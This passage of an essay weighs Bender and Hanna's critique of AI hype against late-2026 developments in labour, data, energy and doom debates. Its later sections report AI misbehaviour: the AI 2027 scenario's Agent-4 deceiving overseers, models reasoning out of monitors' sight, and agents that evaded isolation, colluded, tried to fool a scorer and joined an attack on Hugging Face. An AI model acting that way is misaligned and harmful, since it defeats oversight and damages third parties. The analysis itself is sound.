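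A client also has to identify the bad deliverables and pay someone to redo those projects. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. Suppose Fable 5.2 spent that much and succeeded 41.3 percent of the time regardless of the project's price, and the client hired a person whenever it failed. A $200 project would then cost about $270 on average, more than hiring a person from the start, but a $633 project would cost only about $520. Actual spending may be well below the cap, and prices are falling, so trying the model first will probably become more economical.

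### How a bad tool can still cost someone a job

Bender and Hanna argued that AI can be a con and still put people out of work, because layoffs depend on what managers expect or can use as an excuse. Hanna compared AI to a famous economics paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which politicians used to justify austerity and which turned out to contain an error. With AI, she told Hendrix, there isn't even the research, "just a veneer of productivity". Bender had expected officials to sell automation as fairer or more objective. But DOGE, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in the US government, seemed to want to destroy services rather than provide them, so she wasn't sure why it bothered to automate at all.

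The answer is sound but incomplete. A manager can sack people because of a false belief, and they still lose their jobs. But an employer who has replaced good staff with a useless tool will eventually notice, so the argument depends on the step where people come back as contractors. It also leaves out tools that work, which can displace people who may not be asked back.

By late 2026, the first half of Hanna's line, "AI is not going to take your job," is therefore weaker than the second. It was sensible advice for an animator when the best agent failed 39 out of 40 projects, but it is risky now that an agent fails fewer than 6 in 10. Employment figures through 2025 don't show mass displacement, but they mostly reflect the effects of weaker systems.

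### The people who label the data

Bender objects to companies selling systems as fully automated "when it's always people". Some of those people are data workers in poor countries. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that the outsourcing company Sama had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT.

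Bender and Hanna pointed to the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers investigate and publish accounts of their own workplaces. Milagros Miceli, who interviewed Hanna in Berlin, leads the project. Hanna also mentioned the African Content Moderators Union and an association of data labellers. She acknowledged that these groups were small. Labour conditions vary so much between countries that organising across borders is very hard, and she doubted that the groups would burst the AI bubble. Bender thought even small beginnings mattered because they make hidden work visible.

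This part of their case is stronger than the part about office jobs, because reading the worst of a chatbot's training data harms moderators whether or not the chatbot works well.

"Always people" is true of some unexpected uses of AI, though it is too sweeping as a claim about all of them. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human judges of the Remote Labor Index with an AI judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, compared with 6.25 percent from the human judges. One of GPT-5.5's entries was an attractive picture of a bathroom made by an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was a shapeless mess. A judge had to open the model to catch this.

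### Data taken and data given

Bender and Hanna object to companies copying people's writing, pictures and voices without asking. Their counterexample is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that built speech recognition for the Māori language. It asked the community for recordings and got more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. It kept control of the recordings under a licence based on guardianship, so outside companies can't simply take them and sell products back to the people who spoke.

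Te Hiku shows that consent is practical for a tool with a clear purpose and a community that wants it. Nobody could gather the text for a large language model this way, because they would have to ask many millions of writers. Bender and Hanna would presumably reply that this is a reason not to build one. A less drastic answer is to pay people for their work, as Mazeika and colleagues did when they bought existing projects from freelancers for an average of $41 each. The freelancers gave permission, but $41 is not much for work used to measure how soon a machine can replace them.

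Anthropic has since settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). This is a victory for authors but a limited one for consent. The claims concerned how Anthropic had obtained the books, and two California judges had found in June 2025 that training could be fair use, which needs no permission, though one added that copying works for training without permission would often be illegal.

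Conversations with chatbots are another kind of data, and they are valuable to advertisers. A prediction at the book's online launch in May 2025 that ChatGPT would carry advertising proved correct. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements for American users on its free and cheapest plans, and said it would not show users' conversations to advertisers. The prediction wasn't daring, since many free internet services are funded by advertising.

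### Turbines in Memphis

Bender called it "magical thinking" to burn more fuel now in the hope that AI will solve climate change later. Hanna put more weight on local air pollution. Her main example was Memphis, where Musk's company xAI used gas turbines to power a data centre. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines at the site, none of which had an air permit. The county approved 15 that July.

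One question uses little energy. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant took 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, a billion prompts a day would need a steady 10 megawatts, a small fraction of what the largest data centres draw. But the figure excludes training, and a median prompt is a poor guide to the energy used by an agent that works on a project for 24 hours. People in Memphis breathe the exhaust from the whole site, so a low figure per question doesn't address their complaint.

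### Contracts, laws and refusal

Bender told Hendrix that laws protecting workers' right to organise are "a really important kind of AI regulation". The best-known example of such organising is the Writers Guild of America, whose members struck for 148 days in 2023. Under their new contract, studios can't require a writer to use AI and must disclose any AI-generated material they give a writer. Hanna also cited journalists at Ziff Davis and Law360, and SEIU Local 668, which represents public service workers in Pennsylvania. The local has set up a technology committee and negotiated contract language on generative AI.

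Contracts like these are well suited to the harm she described, because they let the people who would have to babysit a system argue about it before it is introduced. But few American workers belong to a union, as Hanna acknowledged, and the freelancers whose work makes up most of the Remote Labor Index have no employer to bargain with.

Existing law covers some of these harms. Hanna said that gig workers in California had had some success using the state's privacy act to obtain data about themselves, and that someone in Britain had used European-style data protection law against surveillance at work. Bender and Hanna also want data minimisation, which means a company may collect only what it needs for a stated purpose. European law already contains that rule, so much of the remedy is enforcement. On the day of the interview, the US House of Representatives had just voted to stop states from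 regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1.

Their last remedy is strategic refusal, which means declining to use or deploy a system as a form of resistance. It makes most sense where the effort is the purpose of the task. Bender said teachers don't assign essays to keep "the world's supply of student essays topped up". Hanna would rather not call it cheating when a student hands in ChatGPT output, because doing so blames people who may have jobs and too many classes. She wants teachers to redesign the assignments. Refusal is harder for an employee whose manager has already bought the software, because someone who refuses alone may lose the job. The Writers Guild, by contrast, could refuse on behalf of thousands of people at once.

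## Why do they reject both boosters and doomers, and how did AI safety advocates reply?

Bender and Hanna propose remedies, such as union contracts and data protection law, that address what companies and managers do with AI. They think predictions of superintelligence, whether hopeful or frightening, distract politicians from those practices. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a podcast interview from autumn 2025, Bender said that boosters and doomers both see AI as a single thing that is imminent and inevitable. She called their views "the same position with just a different twist at the end".

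They add that stories of doom advertise the product, distract from present harms, come from a particular set of futurist ideologies and give people a false idea of protest. Some of these claims hold up much better than others.

### One future, two endings

*The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender's (2025) essay for Tech Policy Press, begins with the term AGI, or artificial general intelligence. The term roughly means a system that matches people across most mental tasks, but companies define it to suit themselves. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender argue that such a vague promise lets powerful people put off awkward questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed "universal basic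 compute", a share of computing power for everyone, though people can't live on computing power.

They then describe two versions of the same future. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist at Google, expects superintelligence to bring abundance, while the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky fears that people will build it before they can control it.

AI safety advocates rarely answered the book directly, and no safety organisation appears to have published a reply. The most detailed response is *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review on the blog Bentham's Newsletter that quotes Bender's conversation with Robert Wright. The reviewer points out that "explosion" is hard to define precisely but things still explode. This is right, so the lack of a definition can't show that AGI is impossible. But the argument doesn't affect the essay's better point, that a company can announce AGI whenever the announcement is useful.

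In the book, Bender and Hanna also reject alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend, because they think it presupposes that AI development is inevitable. The reviewer replies that a government can plan for bioweapons without thinking anyone is bound to build them. A simpler objection is that many safety advocates are trying to prevent AI development. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risks, published an open letter in 2023 asking developers to pause, and another group, which Hanna has mocked, is called Stop AI.

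Hanna told KQED that only a very narrow segment of doomers oppose building AI, and that the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario "works at OpenAI". He had already left, and the words "former OpenAI researcher" had been read out on her own podcast that April. She was right that many people who work on alignment have jobs at the companies building the systems. The charge that they assume AI is inevitable may be fair to some of them, but it poorly describes people who want a pause.

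### How they treat a booster

Bender and Hanna (2025) spent an hour discussing a book by Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and AI investor, and the writer Greg Beato in *The Anti-Bookclub Tackles 'Superagency'*, a podcast episode recorded on 3 March. Hoffman and Beato divide people into doomers, gloomers, zoomers and bloomers. Gloomers dwell on present problems, zoomers want to accelerate AI development, and bloomers, including Hoffman, are optimists. Hanna guessed that she and Bender were gloomers.

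Many of the hosts' objections were simple and good. Hoffman and Beato write that technology will contribute "30 to 80%" of any effective solution to the world's most pressing problems. Bender noticed that the book has footnotes, but none for this claim. Hoffman and Beato also suggest that AI could translate animal calls to help protect endangered species. Bender replied that people already know what is harming the animals, mainly lost habitat and climate change, but there isn't enough political will to address it. When they imagined an automated therapist for $19.99 a month, she asked why they hadn't considered training more therapists. She also found an early passage where they write that language models have "no grounded model of the world", which they seem to forget in later chapters.

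None of this depends on how capable AI becomes, so it has aged well. Hanna's theory about the purpose of *Superagency* has aged badly. She called the book "a death rattle", an attempt to reassure investors who were getting nervous. In November 2026 investors bought about $81 billion of shares in Anthropic, which the Associated Press described as the biggest initial public offering ever. A bubble can still burst after such an offering, but the industry was clearly not dying in March 2025.

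### Is fear good advertising?

Bender thinks warnings of doom are another form of hype, because saying that your system could kill everyone also implies that it is very powerful. She made the same point to the BBC in May 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her calling the warnings "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

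Even people who take the risk seriously can see why this is persuasive. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, an article criticising Bender and Hanna, quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge. He said that newcomers hear chief executives warn that their technology might destroy the world, watch them build it anyway, and conclude that they are either psychopaths or don't believe what they are saying.

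Advertising is a much worse explanation for warnings about AI when they come from people who have nothing to sell. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They were not replying to Bender and Hanna, but their reactions are useful evidence about their motives. They were somewhat relieved that AGI then looked further away than they had thought. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. People trying to advertise AGI would be unlikely to welcome a delay. Even when a warning does help a company's sales, it can still be true.

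### Does it distract from present harms?

Hanna told KQED that Schumer's question about p(doom) was the wrong one when people were already using AI to make deepfake pornography and to choose targets in Gaza. In the book, she and Bender say that safety advocates ignore suffering in poor countries while worrying about hypothetical rogue algorithms.

The reviewer at Bentham's Newsletter answers that effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI, fund charities that save about 50,000 lives a year, mostly in poor countries. If that is right, the accusation of indifference is unfair. The donations don't settle whether discussing extinction leaves politicians less time for face recognition. It probably does to some extent, since hearings are short, but Bender and Hanna assume this without measuring it.

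Transformer makes nearly the opposite accusation, that the dismissal is the distraction. It argues that much of the intellectual left has adopted Bender's view of language models as settled fact, often third-hand, and so has little to say about what to do if the systems become very capable. In its account, people who think AI is fake need only expose it or wait for the bubble to burst. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI says in the article that whoever gets to a big problem first "gets to set all the rules" for debating it.

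This criticism is partly wrong about Bender and Hanna, who do propose policies on labour, data and the right to refuse. It applies better to their position on loss of control, where they mostly advise against building the systems. That advice doesn't help a legislator decide what to require of a company that has already built one.

### The light cone

Bender and Hanna trace talk of superintelligence to a group of futurist ideologies for which Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL. The group includes effective altruism, transhumanism (the hope of using technology to go beyond human biology), and longtermism (which gives great weight to people who may live in the far future).

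Bender and Hanna write that longtermism has its origins in the eugenics movement. The reviewer makes two good replies. The first is that their only evidence is that Julian Huxley, who coined the word "transhumanism", was a eugenicist, and that an idea's origins can't show it to be false. The second is that Bender and Hanna have the argument for longtermism backwards. The argument starts from the claims that future people matter, that there could be a great many of them and that we can affect their lives. Filling space with trillions of people is at most a conclusion that some longtermists draw from these claims and others reject.

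Bender made a cleverer point about ideology when her podcast discussed *AI 2027*. In that scenario, a superintelligent system decides that waiting a few years to colonise space would lose only "a tiny sliver of the light cone". (A light cone is everything in space and time that a signal sent from here and now could reach.) She found it very funny that *AI 2027* imagined a mind far beyond its authors' own and gave it the opinions of a longtermist.

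The authors answer in a footnote, which the hosts read aloud, that the machine goes into space "for the resources". Energy and raw materials are useful for almost any large goal, so a system could pursue them without sharing its makers' philosophy. The harder question is whether such systems will have large goals at all, and tracing who influenced whom can't settle that.

### The *AI 2027* episode

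On 3 April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI agents to speed up AI research, so that each new agent arrives sooner. By September 2027 its fourth model, Agent-4, is a superhuman AI researcher and is deceiving the people who run it. In one ending, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and its successors eventually kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain brings in outside experts, catches Agent-4 lying and slows down. Kokotajlo and his co-authors called the pace of the 2027 events roughly their median guess and said it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

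In *AGI*, recorded eighteen days later, Bender and Hanna (2025) treated this as bad fan fiction. Hanna said she did not want to debate people whose every assumption was absurd, and Bender said, "we're gonna ridicule them". But its authors had written that they were making concrete predictions so that people could later see who was right, and by December 2026 readers can check several of the things the hosts laughed at.

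**Automated AI research.** Hanna said it was "really bonkers" to think that this sort of automated experiment had any bearing on how real science works. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The evaluation group METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in its November *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. But Google DeepMind told Decrypt in October that it had seen no significant speed-up. Hanna was wrong about whether AI could do a useful share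 of this work. It is not yet known whether AI research can be fully automated, or whether runaway progress would follow as it does in the story.

The scenario's Agent-1 takes 3 × 10²⁷ operations to train, 150 times the estimate for GPT-4. Hanna asked where the number came from and suggested that companies were already cutting back on data centres, but by the autumn she was telling KQED that their data centres were among the largest technological projects ever. Her doubts about the number were better founded. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than a thirtieth of the forecast, to train most of the Claude models it released that year. Other companies may have done bigger runs. But better algorithms mattered more than size at Anthropic, so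 the forecasters' mistake isn't reassuring.

*AI 2027* imagines AI models that reason in a form people can't read. A language model works out each new piece of text in a series of layers, and results from the later layers can get back to the earlier ones only as text. A model that needs more steps than it has layers must therefore write down some of its working, where people can read it. In the scenario, models instead pass their internal numbers straight back, which it calls "neuralese". Bender explained this accurately and then complained about calling the written version "thinking", and Hanna improvised a blues song about an employee of OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, trying to read neuralese. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.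 They could do so without neuralese if more of the work fits inside the layers. Neuralese is therefore still a forecast, but people are already partly unable to read how models reason.

The scenario has 10,000 people demonstrating against AI in Washington in 2026. Hanna, who studies protest, was angrier about this than about anything else in it. She said that people protest about jobs, the economy and other pressing problems in their lives, and that the authors had no idea how politics happens. A listener noticed that the word "union" never appeared. Hanna thought the authors were imagining something like Stop AI, whose protests, she said, attracted "10 nerds" worried about extinction.

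She added that 10,000 was small for Washington, where protests against the Iraq war had reached 300,000. The low number makes the forecast easier to meet. It is still unclear whether a single march reached that size in 2026. Her account of what motivates people fits the November elections fairly well. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale noted that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and utility bills that people blamed on data centres.

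### Footnote 19 and the break-in at Hugging Face

In footnote 19, *AI 2027* tells readers who doubt that AI understands anything to pretend the text says "behaves as if it understands". The story comes out the same either way. Bender called this an "end run" around the fact that the systems are synthetic text extruding machines. She said the difference matters because believing what a machine writes is nothing like knowing that it is only synthetic text.

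That is a sensible answer about chatbots, whose text usually does harm by persuading somebody, but an agent's output can do harm without a reader because other software executes it as commands. The reviewer at Bentham's Newsletter makes a related objection to the book, which describes the doom scenario as one where machines become "sentient" enough to have preferences of their own. Safety advocates have said many times that consciousness isn't needed for such a scenario. They worry about a system that pursues a goal over many steps and does damage along the way.

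A real case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They joined the attack even though their written reasoning showed they had recognized it was out of bounds.

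Bender could fairly object that "trying" and "reasoning" are the investigators' interpretations of more synthetic text. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened however one describes it, and it didn't require a chatbot to fool anyone. On this point footnote 19 was right and Bender was wrong, because a system can be dangerous just by behaving as if it understands. The break-in is much weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction, since the agents were working toward a test score and the attack tailed off once many of their runs had ended.

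### Who is responsible?

Bender and Hanna's best answer is that a company and its staff remain responsible for what their software does. Bender told KQED that describing computers as if they acted by themselves "shifts the people out of the frame". The topics listed in the notes to AI for All Tomorrows' podcast *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna* (2025) include how stories of "rogue AI" obscure corporate accountability.

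In the Hugging Face case, for example, saying that "agents broke into a company" leaves out that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, gave some an impossible task by mistake and failed to keep them apart. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI that November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

But people can decide whom to blame and still not know how to prevent the next attack. A dog's owner is responsible when it bites, so the owner has to think about what the dog might do without a command. If OpenAI must answer for its agents, its engineers need to know when those agents will ignore their instructions, and finding that out is a large part of alignment research. Anyone who wants companies held responsible therefore has a reason to want this research, even if they would rather the companies had never built the agents.

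Bender and Hanna already want some of the same things as AI safety advocates. In *Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato ridicule a Future of Life Institute letter for asking developers to show that their systems are safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Bender thought the letter was ridiculous too, but she said Hoffman and Beato's complaint made no sense, since due process is for people, not products. She also noticed that the book eventually treats doomers and gloomers as one group that wants to regulate everything to a halt. She thought this misrepresented her, though the two groups do look alike to an investor, because both would let governments restrict what companies release.

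Some safety advocates have looked for an alliance with critics like Bender and Hanna. In *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an admirer of the novelist Cory Doctorow tries to argue him out of his cynicism about the movement. Bender and Hanna are less willing to form an alliance. In the book they say that if they joined forces with people who consider extinction more important, they would constantly have to defend the importance of racial and economic harms.

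Bender and Hanna also criticized Senator Bernie Sanders, who might have seemed a natural go-between because he is a left-wing politician who worries about both workers and superintelligence. In spring 2026 he held a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) treated the recording as they had treated *AI 2027*, and their episode notes called the panel the latest stop on his "descent into doomerism".
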